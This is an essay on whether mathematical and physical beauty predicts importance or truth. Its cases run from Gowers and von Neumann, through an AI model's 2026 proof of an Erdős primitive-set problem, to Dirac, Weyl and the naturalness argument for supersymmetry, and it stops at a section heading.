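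Szemerédi won the Abel Prize in 2012, and the citation mentioned the effect of his work on number theory and ergodic theory. László Lovász and Avi Wigderson shared the prize in 2021 for work spanning combinatorics and computer science.

Taste in mathematics depends partly on the community. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2007), a blog post named after Gowers's essay, the philosopher David Corfield remarked that Tao's writing displays a different aesthetic from that of Corfield's fellow bloggers, who mostly prefer very general theories of structure. In *The Two Cultures Again* (2010), Corfield joked that by 2050 a few beautiful statements would sum up much of the mathematics those bloggers favor, but he doubted that the statements would cover questions such as the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns sequences of +1s and −1s. Tao solved that problem in 2015 by other means.

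### When taste was right

Gowers also made one of the best recorded forecasts that came true. Erdős's bound and a simple argument in the other direction show that *R*(*k*) lies between 2^(*k*/2) and 4^*k*, which for *k* = 10 means between 32 and about a million. Gowers asked whether anyone could replace the 4 with a smaller number. He admitted that he was almost embarrassed to care, because he expected many colleagues to see the question as a mere puzzle, but he predicted that a solution was almost bound to introduce a major new technique. The existing argument for the upper bound throws away most of the network and looks only at the surroundings of a few points. A better bound seemed to need a method for handling the whole network, and nobody had one.

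In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe used a new method to reduce the 4 to about 3.993. Other mathematicians soon simplified and improved the method and adapted it to related problems. Gowers had been right, against the prevailing taste, that the problem mattered. He judged this from months of work on the problem, which had shown him exactly where every known method failed, and beauty had little to do with it.

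In the late 1970s Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional space of a certain broad kind can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few regular geometries. By his account, the conjecture went against the previous thirty years' trend in topology, and topologists took a while to see what it meant or why it was relevant. Perelman's proof of it in 2002–2003 also settled the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Thurston had judged what was worth pursuing much better than his community had, so it is hard to say whether mathematicians' taste succeeded or failed.

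The most public example is the list of 23 problems that Hilbert drew up for the 1900 congress in Paris. Within weeks the American mathematician George Bruce Halsted called the paper epoch-making, and he was right. The tenth problem asked for a procedure to decide whether an equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970 mathematicians completed the proof that no such procedure exists, using the theory of what computers can and cannot do. But the list became important partly because solving one of its problems brought fame. Halsted's forecast also covered only one paper, and we would want to know how many other papers from 1900 were called epoch-making.

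### Von Neumann's warning

Von Neumann, who worked on quantum mechanics, computers and the atomic bomb as well as pure mathematics, agreed with Hardy about how mathematicians choose problems. He wrote in *The Mathematician* (1947) that they select problems and judge success mainly by aesthetic criteria. A physicist usually has to resolve a contradiction that experiments have revealed, but a mathematician who gets stuck can turn to something else.

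Von Neumann worried more than Hardy about the consequences of letting beauty guide mathematics. He believed that mathematical ideas originate in experience, even if the connection is long and obscure. As a subject moves further from that source, it risks becoming art for art's sake, developing along the line of least resistance, splitting into insignificant branches and ending as a disorganised mass of details. He took a baroque style as the sign of danger, and thought the only remedy was to return to more or less directly empirical ideas.

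Von Neumann's warning gives a reason to expect beauty to be a worse guide in some areas of mathematics than in others. If mathematicians' tastes grew out of problems about motion, quantity and space, those tastes may work well near such problems and become less reliable where nothing outside mathematics corrects them. Von Neumann allowed two exceptions, for subjects closely related to others with stronger ties to experience, and for subjects influenced by people with exceptionally well-developed taste. The second exception makes the warning hard to test, because he gave no way to recognise such taste beforehand. If an abstract subject flourishes, one can always say that the people in it had good taste. He also named no subject that had degenerated, on the grounds that examples would be too technical.

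He did give two examples that point the other way. Mathematicians conceived differential geometry and group theory as abstract subjects and nearly always pursued them that way, but both proved very useful in physics, after about a decade in one case and a century in the other. In an older example, Greek geometers studied conic sections, including the ellipse, some eighteen centuries before Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses.

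Such cases are the usual defence of pure taste. Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued similarly in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939) that most discoveries of great benefit came from people who wanted to satisfy their curiosity and had no thought of use. The defence shows that pure mathematics can turn out to be useful in ways nobody planned. It doesn't show that beauty identifies which parts will, because Flexner was praising curiosity, and people can be curious about ugly things. It also leaves out the abstract theories from the same years that no physicist has ever needed.

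### What a fair test would need

A few forecasts scattered over a century, even ones as clear as Poincaré's and Gowers's, can't settle how well taste predicts importance. A fair test would collect secret ratings in advance, which the experiments on mathematicians did not do, and would ask the raters to score beauty separately from expected importance. Otherwise a correct forecast could come from technical reasoning like Gowers's rather than from a sense of beauty.

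A test of beauty as a guide would also need to compare it with another guide. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new results turn out to matter, and one panel picks the 100 most beautiful, while another ignores beauty and picks 100 that remove an obstacle to several other problems.

| Invented case | Results picked | Picks that turned out to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 100 | 5 |
| Picking the most beautiful | 100 | 15 |
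| Picking those that remove an obstacle | 100 | 20 |

Choosing by beauty does three times as well as chance here, but it is the less reliable of the two guides. It could still be worth consulting, because if only five of the important results are on both lists, the beauty list includes ten that the other panel missed.

Even if the ratings stayed secret, mathematicians would still be drawn to results they found beautiful. One could measure the effect of this attention by pairing new results with equal ratings and publicising one of each pair, chosen at random, through lectures and prizes. If the publicised results led to much more good mathematics than their partners, attention would explain part of the apparent success of taste.

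Anyone testing whether beauty picks out the results that matter would have to state in advance what counts as mattering and when they will stop counting. One of von Neumann's examples took a decade to become useful in physics, and another took a century. Fermat's result of 1640 was first used in ciphers more than three hundred years later, so a test of practical use that ended after even two hundred years would have counted it as a failure.

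## Does a taste for elegance make mathematicians miss proofs?

Nobody can count the theorems that mathematicians miss by trying only elegant routes, because there is no record of proofs that no one has found. But in April 2026 a machine found a short proof that experts had missed for 60 years, and some of them then tried to explain how they had missed it.

### A random walk down through the divisors

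The proof answers a question that Paul Erdős posed with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi in 1966. It is number 1196 in an online collection of Erdős's problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains. The question concerns *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} is not, because 4 divides 12. The primes also form a primitive set. Erdős measured a primitive set by adding up

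1/(*a* log *a*)

for every member *a*, where log is the natural logarithm. He proved in 1935 that there is a limit which this sum never exceeds, leaving aside the set that contains only 1. In 2022 Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, proved that the primes give the largest sum, about 1.637.

Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a set is at least *x*, the sum is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. Lichtman could only prove this with about 1.399 in place of 1.

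Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he knew nothing of its history. The model found a proof in 80 minutes. *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) then rewrote and extended the argument. Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao are among its eight authors.

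The central idea is a random walk that starts at a number *n* and keeps moving to smaller divisors. It uses the von Mangoldt function, Λ(*q*), which equals log *p* if *q* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. The values of Λ(*q*) over all the divisors *q* of *n* add up to log *n*. For 12, the divisors 2 and 4 each contribute log 2, 3 contributes log 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The fractions Λ(*q*)/log *n* therefore add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of moving from *n* to *n*/*q* at each step.

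| From 12, divide by | Arrive at | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2/log 12, about 0.28 |
| 3 | 4 | log 3/log 12, about 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 | log 2/log 12, about 0.28 |

Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so a walk cannot visit two members of a primitive set. For example, a walk from 12 might visit 4 or 6, but not both. It visits one of them with probability 0.72, and otherwise jumps straight to 3.

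To prove the conjecture, Alexeev and colleagues start walks from large numbers, in amounts chosen so that each number *n* from *x* upwards receives 1/(*n* log *n*) visits on average. This is possible because the steps nearly preserve that pattern. A walk reaches *n* from a multiple *nq*, which receives 1/(*nq* log(*nq*)) visits, and it makes that step with probability Λ(*q*)/log(*nq*). The average number of arrivals at *n* is therefore the sum, over all *q*, of

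Λ(*q*)/(*nq* log²(*nq*)).

Over long runs of numbers Λ(*q*) averages about 1, so the sum is close to an integral:

(1/*n*) ∫₁^∞ d*q*/(*q* log²(*nq*)) = 1/(*n* log *n*).

It remains to count the walks. Each one eventually drops below *x*, and does so once. If *n* is less than *x*, only multiples *nq* that are at least *x* can send a walk across the line to *n*. The integral then starts at *x*/*n* instead of 1 and gives 1/(*n* log *x*). Adding this up over every *n* below *x* gives

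(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*x*)/log *x*,

which is close to 1. There is therefore about one walk in total, in the sense in which an average can be about one. Since each walk visits a primitive set at most once, the set receives at most about one visit. The average number of visits is also the sum that Erdős defined, so that sum is at most about 1.

### What the walk led to

Earlier researchers had in effect used a different walk, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so goes from 12 to 4 to 2 to 1. The exposition *Erdös primitive set conjecture* explains that Erdős began by replacing log *a* with the logarithm of the largest prime factor of *a*. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), on the blog What's new, Tao explains that dividing by the largest prime favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, so the resulting bound is too big by a factor of about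 1.78. Lichtman had reduced this factor to 1.399, and the new walk removes it.

Alexeev and colleagues used versions of the walk to prove several other results:

- They gave a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem that the primes have the largest sum.
- Lichtman had left open whether, among primitive sets of even numbers, the set containing only 2 has the largest sum. It does, and the sum is about 0.72.
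- They proved a corrected version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin. It concerns numbers whose prime factors all come from a chosen set of odd primes, with at least *k* factors each. Of the primitive sets of such numbers, the one whose members have exactly *k* factors has the largest sum.
- They proved another conjecture from 1966, that any set of whole numbers that is large by a measure related to Erdős's sum contains an endless chain in which each number divides the next.

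GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proofs of problem 1196 and the conjecture about chains by itself, but for Lichtman's theorem, people suggested the walk and some key inequalities. Others soon extended the method to polynomials and permutations, and Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer another of Erdős's questions. The proof thus showed within weeks a fruitfulness that usually takes years to judge, though all of these results lie close to the original problem. Tao told Scientific American that its long-term significance was still unclear.

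### Habit or the prettier opening?

Tao blamed habit. Everyone who had worked on the problem had begun with the same standard moves. He told Scientific American that they "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" and that there seemed to have been a mental block.

They had good reason to, because those moves had worked. Erdős's opening gave him his 1935 theorem, and Lichtman improved it by also tracking the second-largest prime factor. In the discussion at Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Lichtman wrote that he had long hoped to track the *k* largest prime factors. This turned the problem into one about *k*-dimensional integrals, which looked very complicated. On this account, people kept improving a method that was still producing results, whether or not they found the alternative ugly.

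Another explanation, from a lecture by Nikhil Srivastava, is that beauty misled mathematicians. Srivastava is a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley (not the algebraist who admires Leavitt's algebras). According to Orzel's *Beauty Is a Trap?*, he described two obvious ways to begin. Mathematicians preferred the one that looked more elegant, because it allowed some clever tricks early on. The machine did without those tricks and worked through difficult but unglamorous techniques.

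This evidence is second-hand. Orzel, a physicist who had once taught Srivastava, had not written down the problem's number and was only fairly certain it was 1196. He also recalled that an undergraduate had prompted the model, which fits Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto better than Price. But Lichtman, who knew the problem as well as anyone, makes a similar point in Castelvecchi (2026), *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* He compares the proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". That phrase covers both explanations, and he does not say how much each contributed.

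Several things suggest that habit mattered more. One is that the overlooked idea resembles an argument mathematicians already admired, David Lubell's short 1966 proof of a theorem about families of sets in which no set contains another. Lubell built a random chain of sets, each inside the next, and observed that a family of this kind can include at most one set from the chain. Aigner and Ziegler included the argument in *Proofs from THE BOOK*. A number theorist looking for an elegant approach to primitive sets could well have started there.

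Another possibility is that the approach is not hard to find if you don't start with Erdős's opening. Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times and asked it not to search the internet. Eight runs found a proof, each in 38 to 67 minutes, and almost all the runs tried to build a random chain, as Lubell had. None used the von Mangoldt walk, so there must be several ways to prove the result. A contributor to the discussion had raised the problem of survivorship bias. People try models on Erdős's problems thousands of times and mostly report the successes, so a single proof might have been a fluke. Eight out of ten was not a fluke, but Arb Research chose a problem that the model had already solved, so its success rate there is little evidence of how it would do on other problems.

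The finished proof also appealed to mathematical taste. Physics World reports that Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", meaning one fit for Erdős's imaginary book of perfect proofs. Yet he told Scientific American that the model's raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to understand it. That criticism is about the writing, so it is compatible with his praise for the argument. Castelvecchi reports that earlier researchers had rephrased the problem in terms of probability, while the model kept to the original terms. People then described its argument as a random walk, so some of the elegance readers now see in it came from rewriting.

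If taste did play a part, it misled mathematicians about the first step, not the finished proof. They have to judge a first step before seeing where it leads, and a plain one can lead to a proof they would love. The explanations were also all given after people knew the answer, and the experiment with the swapped photographs showed how unreliable such accounts can be.

### Two correct proofs that people disliked

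Nikhil Srivastava's own response to a machine proof was much less happy. He is one of the eleven mathematicians behind First Proof, a test of whether AI can answer the kind of question that comes up in research. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions they had already answered, each with a proof of about five pages or less. They kept their answers encrypted until 13 February 2026, so no model could have learned them from the internet. According to Orzel, the entries included valid proofs for about seven of the ten.

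Srivastava set question 4, which is about polynomials whose roots are all real numbers. There is a rule that combines two such polynomials of the same degree into a third. For *x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂ and *x*² + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂, the result is

*x*² + (*a*₁ + *b*₁)*x* + (*a*₂ + ½*a*₁*b*₁ + *b*₂).

For example, *x*² − 3*x* has roots 0 and 3, and *x*² − 4*x* has roots 0 and 4. Combining them gives *x*² − 7*x* + 6, with roots 1 and 6. The gaps between the roots are 3, 4 and 5, and 3² + 4² = 5². For quadratics, the squares of the gaps always add up this way.

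Polynomials of higher degree have many gaps between their roots, so the question uses a measure, Φ, of how crowded the roots are. For each root, add up 1/(that root − another root) over all the other roots, and square the total. Φ is the sum of these squares. A quadratic whose roots are *d* apart has Φ = 2/*d*², so 1/Φ is half the square of the gap. Srivastava asked whether 1/Φ for the combined polynomial is always at least the sum of the two original values of 1/Φ, and the answer is yes.

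The proof he and his students found makes one big leap, restating the problem in terms of a different kind of mathematical object. After that, the rest seems inevitable. The machine's proof was also correct, but one of the words he used for his reaction to it was "repulsed." Each step was valid and reasonable, but he could see no reason why anyone would take it, and nothing that connected the steps.

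Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem is unpopular for nearly the opposite reason, since its plan is clear. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest. It can't include a region with three neighbours or fewer, because one could remove that region, colour the remaining smaller map with four colours, and put the region back in a colour none of its neighbours has. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that every such smallest map must contain at least one of them, and that no such map can contain any. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

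To show that the list was complete, they gave each region a charge equal to 6 minus the number of its neighbours. If three regions meet at every corner of the map, the total charge is 12, by the formula *V* + *F* = *E* + 2. They then moved charge between nearby regions by fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so some region must end up with a positive charge, which is possible only if the map contains an arrangement on the list. A computer then ruled out the arrangements one by one, using far longer versions of the argument about three neighbours.

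Montano attributes the dislike to gaps in the experience of reading. That explanation fits this proof, because a reader can follow the plan but has to trust the computer on the cases. It doesn't fit the answer to question 4, where a reader can check every step. Both proofs are ugly in Blåsjö's sense, since nobody can take in the whole argument.

If mathematicians had ignored the four-colour proof because it was ugly, they would have lost the work it led to. The method of moving charges, which Appel and Haken took from Heinrich Heesch, became a standard tool for colouring problems. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas used the four-colour theorem to prove the next case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which extends the theorem from maps to networks in general. With Daniel Sanders they also produced a simpler version of the proof, with 633 arrangements. Doubts about the computer's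 part in the proof prompted Georges Gonthier to check all of it in a formal language, which he finished doing in 2005.

Orzel mentions no later use of the disliked answer to question 4, and nobody needed it because Srivastava already had a proof. Problem 1196 is more encouraging because its raw text was unpleasant to read but contained an idea that was used to prove several other theorems.

### Taste when proofs are cheap

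By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were proving so many theorems that mathematicians began to argue about what use human taste still had. In *The Power of Beauty and Elegance* (2026), the probabilist Márton Balázs describes a competition between machines, which have enormous knowledge and computing power, and people, whose intuition for beauty has guided them through a vast number of possible theorems. If machines win in every area, he expects human mathematics to shrink to an exotic art with little funding. But he is optimistic, because he thinks language models are very far from having a useful sense of beauty and cannot search efficiently without one.

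Part of this argument looks weaker now, because AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, after Balázs submitted his essay in September. Either machines can find important proofs without a sense of beauty, or they have something that serves the same purpose. There is a small hint of the latter in the discussion of problem 1196, where one contributor tried to reconstruct the proof with a related model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model showed what we would call taste in a person, strongly favouring the von Mangoldt function because other choices gave a sum that "has no reason to simplify".

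Balázs was also writing about which theorems are worth proving. Machine proofs of famous conjectures can't settle that, because people had already chosen the conjectures. Abouzaid and colleagues make the same distinction. They think most of the important work in modern research is working out what the question is and building a framework in which to answer it, and First Proof tested neither.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman argues that machines can help people explore mathematics but can't take over the role of deciding what matters to people. He reasons that all true theorems are equally true and most have no practical use, so their significance comes from the value people assign to them. When proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians may reasonably value them less, just as appraisers would mark down gold if someone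 invented alchemy.

If Braverman is right, it matters much less whether beauty is a reliable sign of interest, since a community that chooses to value beautiful results can't be mistaken about what it values. But it can still be mistaken about which problems will be fruitful. For example, nobody's preferences affected whether the von Mangoldt walk would settle the Banks–Martin conjecture. Braverman's argument therefore supports the right to choose beautiful problems, but not the belief that those problems will lead to more good mathematics than others.

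In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis takes up Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, and gives an example from his own work. One of his best theorems was easy to prove, and easy to state once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a framework in which to express it. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but its definitions ended up in a 700-page book, and he used one of them to solve a well-known problem. If this example is typical, a sense of beauty may be most useful in choosing definitions, which neither a proof nor a computer check can show to be right or wrong.

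Marcus Zibrowius, a mathematician in Düsseldorf, doubts that the profession ever cared much about beauty. He writes in *Disgusted by AI?* (Zibrowius, 2026) that mathematicians applaud a clear explanation but give jobs to whoever proves a theorem first. He asks when anyone last applied for a grant to find a more digestible proof of a known result. He thinks AI companies are following the mathematicians' own rules, and that the disgust mathematicians feel is partly disgust with themselves.

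His argument also applies to problem 1196. If the rewards went to whoever finished first, anyone who saw an ugly route to the proof had good reason to take it. A conscious distaste for ugly work is therefore an unlikely explanation for missing the proof. The remaining explanations are habit or, as Poincaré supposed, a preference that acts before people are aware of having a choice.

In *Math, Beauty, and Ego* (2026), a student who signs as A.T. supports Zibrowius from personal experience. A.T. describes grieving when an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, and then noticing that the theorems they loved were as beautiful as before. AI had instead threatened their pride in being good at something difficult. Some mathematicians who say they work for beauty may also have mixed motives.

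Faster search weakens the case for filtering proof attempts by elegance, because the filter is useful only when testing an attempt takes much longer than judging its elegance. In Arb Research's runs on problem 1196, eight in ten attempts succeeded, and each took about an hour. At that rate, a researcher needs 1.25 attempts on average, so even a perfect filter would save only about 15 minutes, and one that rejected the successful routes would leave the theorem unproved.

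The bottleneck is now reading proofs. Tao divides solving a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. For problem 1196 the first two steps were extremely quick, while the third still needed slow, expert attention. A taste for elegance could help experts choose which proofs to digest. As an invented example, suppose that machines produce 200 correct proofs, that 20 of them contain an idea worth reusing, and that an expert can digest 25 proofs in a year. If she chooses at random, she finds 2.5 ideas on average. If 30 per cent of the proofs that strike her as elegant contain such an idea, and she reads 25 of those instead, she finds 7.5 on average. She would have to judge the argument rather than the prose, because going by the prose she would probably have rejected the proof of problem 1196.

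She would also have an alternative to beauty as a guide, which earlier mathematicians lacked. She could ask a model to try each new method on twenty related problems overnight, then read the proofs whose methods solved the most.

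## Has beauty been a good guide in physics?

A mathematician with poor taste may waste years, but a proof still settles whether her theorem is true. A physical theory, however, can be elegant and consistent and still fail to describe the world. For example, Euclid's geometry and the non-Euclidean geometry that Poincaré recognised at Coutances are equally consistent, and only measurement can show which of them fits the space around us. Canarutto (2023), in *On mathematics and knowledge*, therefore warns physicists to keep a model and reality distinct, however well the model has worked so far. This makes physics a harder test of beauty than mathematics, but also a cleaner one, because the result of an experiment doesn't depend on taste.

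### Dirac's claim

Dirac (1963) wrote in *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature* that it is more important for a physicist's equations to be beautiful than to agree with experiment.

He drew this moral from a story that Erwin Schrödinger had told him. Louis de Broglie had suggested that particles have waves associated with them, and Schrödinger looked for a beautiful equation to describe those waves. He started from the relation in Einstein's theory between a particle's energy *E*, momentum *p* and mass *m*, where *c* is the speed of light:

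*E*² = *p*²*c*² + *m*²*c*⁴.

When Schrödinger applied his first wave equation to the hydrogen atom, the answers disagreed with experiment, and he dropped the work for some months. Then he noticed that a rougher version, which ignored relativity, did agree, and he published that. Dirac blamed the disagreement on the electron's spin, which nobody knew about at the time. He thought Schrödinger could have published a more accurate equation sooner if he had trusted his first one.

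Dirac therefore had a sensible reason for his claim, since a mismatch with experiment may come from some minor feature that later work will clear up, and a physicist shouldn't discard a good idea at the first failure. He also thought that the fundamental laws found so far involve very beautiful mathematics, so studying beautiful mathematics is a way to guess the next ones. McAllister points out that Dirac used beauty both to direct research and to evaluate the resulting theories. The Schrödinger story supports the first use much better than the second.

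The equation Schrödinger abandoned, now called the Klein–Gordon equation, is wrong for the electron. It makes the small splitting of hydrogen's second energy level 8/3 times its true value, and physicists now use it for particles without spin. Schrödinger could not have known whether the mismatch was minor. Werner Heisenberg reached quantum mechanics before him by working closely from measurements, as Dirac acknowledges in his article. Dirac promised a "sure line of progress" only to someone who seeks beauty and has "really a sound insight", and it is usually hard to tell who has such insight until the results are known.

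### The positron and the infinities

Dirac's own equation of 1928 is better evidence. He wanted an equation in which the energy appears by itself instead of squared. For motion along a line, that means finding *A* and *B* such that

*E* = *Apc* + *Bmc*².

Squaring the right side gives *A*²*p*²*c*² + (*AB* + *BA*)*pmc*³ + *B*²*m*²*c*⁴. This matches Einstein's relation only if *A*² = 1, *B*² = 1 and *AB* + *BA* = 0. No ordinary numbers satisfy all three conditions, but matrices (square tables of numbers) can, because the order in which one multiplies them matters. One solution is

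*A* = (0 1 / 1 0), *B* = (1 0 / 0 −1),

where the slash separates the rows.

In three dimensions the matrices need four rows and four columns, so the electron's wave has four parts. Two of them account for the electron's spin, which Dirac had not assumed. The other two seemed to describe a particle of positive charge. Dirac at first took it for the proton, the only positive particle then known, although a proton is over 1,800 times as heavy as an electron. Hermann Weyl and Robert Oppenheimer argued that the particle's mass had to equal the electron's. Dirac accepted this in 1931 and predicted a new particle, the positron, which Carl Anderson found the next year. According to Physics World's *the beauty of physics*, the physicist Jim Al-Khalili chose this example when a radio presenter asked how beauty had led Dirac to new physics.

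Dirac would have done better to trust his equation sooner. But he had built it to satisfy both relativity and quantum mechanics, which experiments already supported, and very few equations satisfy both. Its success may therefore be due as much to those strict requirements as to his sense of beauty.

Dirac's taste misled him about the infinities in quantum theory. Calculations of how an electron interacts with its own field give infinite corrections to its mass and charge. Physicists absorb these into the measured values, a procedure called *renormalisation*, and then get finite answers. Dirac found this illogical. He suspected that it would not survive and that its remarkable agreement with experiment was a "fluke". Physicists went on to use the same procedure to build the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. Theory and measurement now agree on the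 strength of the electron's magnetism to eleven decimal places.

### An idea that failed and came back

Weyl said that he usually chose the beautiful over the true. According to the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, Weyl gave his 1918 theory of gravity and electromagnetism as an example. Weyl supposed that there is no absolute standard of length. In his theory, a measuring rod carried from place to place grows or shrinks by a factor of *e*^*S*, where *S* depends on the electromagnetic field along the route, so two equal rods that travel by different routes could end up with different lengths. Einstein admired the idea but objected that atoms would behave like the rods, so hydrogen atoms with different histories would emit light of different colours, which they don't.

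In 1929 Weyl applied the same idea to the electron's wave, with the factor *e*^(*iS*), where *i* is the square root of −1. This factor shifts the wave's crests without changing its size, so atoms still emit the same colours of light. Two parts of a wave that travel by different routes can still get out of step, and experimenters have observed this. Physicists still call the principle *gauge* symmetry, after Weyl's word for a standard of length, and it now underlies every force in the Standard Model.

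This is the best case for holding on to a beautiful idea after an experiment has refuted it. But Einstein's objection, not beauty, revealed what was wrong with the first version, and the repair needed quantum mechanics, which did not exist in 1918.

Frank Wilczek shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The Templeton Foundation quotes him describing his usual method as "proposing objects of mathematical beauty as models for Nature". In an interview in Why Are We Here's *Examples of Beauty and Truth in Science*, he says that he and his colleagues guessed a beautiful generalisation of Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, worked out the consequences and checked them against nature. He adds that it was all they could do. The calculations were hard, and there were too few data to choose among complicated theories. In that situation it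 made sense to try simple equations first, just as it makes sense to try short routes to a proof first, whether or not simple theories are more likely to be true.

### Beautiful theories that were false

Wilczek traces his method to Plato, and so could Johannes Kepler. In 1596, years before he found that the planets move in ellipses, Kepler tried to explain the sizes of their orbits. Six planets were known, with five gaps between them, and there are exactly five regular solids. Each solid fits between two spheres, one touching its corners and the other its faces. Kepler nested the solids and spheres inside one another:

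| Solid | Planets on either side | Ratio of the two spheres | Ratio of average distances from the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Saturn, Jupiter | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| Tetrahedron | Jupiter, Mars | 3.00 | 3.41 |
| Dodecahedron | Mars, Earth | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| Icosahedron | Earth, Venus | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| Octahedron | Venus, Mercury | 1.73 | 1.87 |

The fit is within about 17 per cent, and Kepler improved it by giving the spheres some thickness, since each planet's distance from the Sun varies. But the discovery of Uranus in 1781 added a sixth gap, and there is no sixth regular solid. We now regard the distances as accidents of how the solar system formed. Kepler's mistake was partly to think they needed a deep explanation, as Steven Weinberg says in an interview reported by the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield in *Lost in Math?* (Butterfield, 2019).

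In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed that the universe looks the same at all times as well as from all places. Since the universe is expanding, new matter would have to appear to keep its density constant, at a rate of around one hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years. This *steady-state* theory needed no beginning of time. But astronomers found more faint, distant radio sources than the theory predicted, which suggested that the universe had once been different. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a faint glow of microwaves from every direction, which the rival Big Bang theory explained easily. Dennis Sciama, who had supported the steady-state theory, wrote of his sadness at losing an idea with such sweep and beauty.

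Grand unified theories treat the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as aspects of one force. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow published the simplest in 1974. They put the electron and a neutrino, which has no charge, in a family with three varieties of antiquark, and the charges in such a family must add up to zero. Since the electron's charge is −1, each antiquark's must be +⅓, which is correct. This helps explain why the charges in an atom balance exactly.

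But the theory also implies that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most roughly 10³¹ years. A thousand tonnes of water contain about 3 × 10³² protons, so at least about 30 should decay each year. By 1983, physicists watching several thousand tonnes of water in an Ohio salt mine had seen no decays. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since raised the lower limit on the proton's lifetime above 10³⁴ years for the decay that should be most common according to the theory. More complicated unified theories remain possible, but they lack the simplicity of this one.

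These famous successes and failures can't show how often beautiful theories succeed, because of survivorship bias. In recent decades, though, a whole field relied on a single aesthetic preference and stated it before the data came in.

### Why the Higgs boson looked unnatural

The preference was for *naturalness*, the expectation that a theory should not need very finely adjusted constants. Butterfield illustrates the opposite, *fine-tuning*, with a quantity of one millionth that arises as a difference:

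1,000,000.000001 − 1,000,000 = 0.000001.

If the first number were one part in a million larger, the answer would be about a million times as large. A physicist who found such a subtraction in a theory would suspect that something was keeping the two numbers nearly equal.

The Higgs boson, which physicists discovered at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2012, seems to present the same problem. Its mass is 125 GeV, where a GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton. Through quantum effects, other particles contribute to the square of this mass, and the contributions grow with the square of the highest energy at which the theory still holds. If Λ is that energy, *c* is now a number not much smaller than 1, and *m*₀ is the mass the theory starts with, then

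*m*² = *m*₀² + *c*Λ².

New physics must appear by the *Planck scale* at the latest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, where the quantum effects of gravity become strong. If the Standard Model holds up to that energy, the contributions are of the order of the Planck scale squared. Since (125/(1.2 × 10¹⁹))² is about 10⁻³⁴, the two terms on the right have to cancel to about 34 digits. The figure depends on the scale one chooses. Jeanty and Lee (2026), in *Rare and Experimentally Challenging Supersymmetry Signatures*, put the Planck scale at 10¹⁸ GeV and get one part in 10³².

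The other particles in the Standard Model don't have this problem, because symmetries keep the corrections to their masses small. Physicists hoped to find a symmetry that would do the same for the Higgs boson.

### Why physicists expected supersymmetry

*Supersymmetry* gives every known particle a partner of the opposite kind, so that a matter particle has a force-type partner and vice versa. The partners' contributions to the Higgs mass have the opposite sign. If each particle weighed exactly as much as its partner, the contributions would cancel, but then experimenters would have found the partners long ago. The partners must therefore be heavier, and Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, shows what is left over in the case of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. The remaining correction to the square of the Higgs mass is roughly

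*M*²/(16π²),

where *M* measures how much heavier the partners are. Since 16π² is about 158, and the square of the Higgs mass is 15,625 GeV², one can estimate how much tuning each value of *M* would require:

| *M* | Correction to the squared mass | Correction as a multiple of the measured value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GeV | 6,300 GeV² | 0.4 |
| 10,000 GeV | 630,000 GeV² | 40 |
| 1,000,000 GeV | 6.3 billion GeV² | 400,000 |

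These estimates leave out some factors that make the tuning worse, but they show why theorists expected partners at around 1,000 GeV, within the LHC's range. Gordon Kane wrote in 2001 that the partners could not be very much heavier than the Z boson (91 GeV) "if this whole approach is valid".

Physicists had reasons besides beauty to favour supersymmetry. As Jeanty and Lee explain, the lightest partner particle might be the dark matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, and the extra particles would help the strengths of three forces meet at a single value at high energy.

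### What the searches have found

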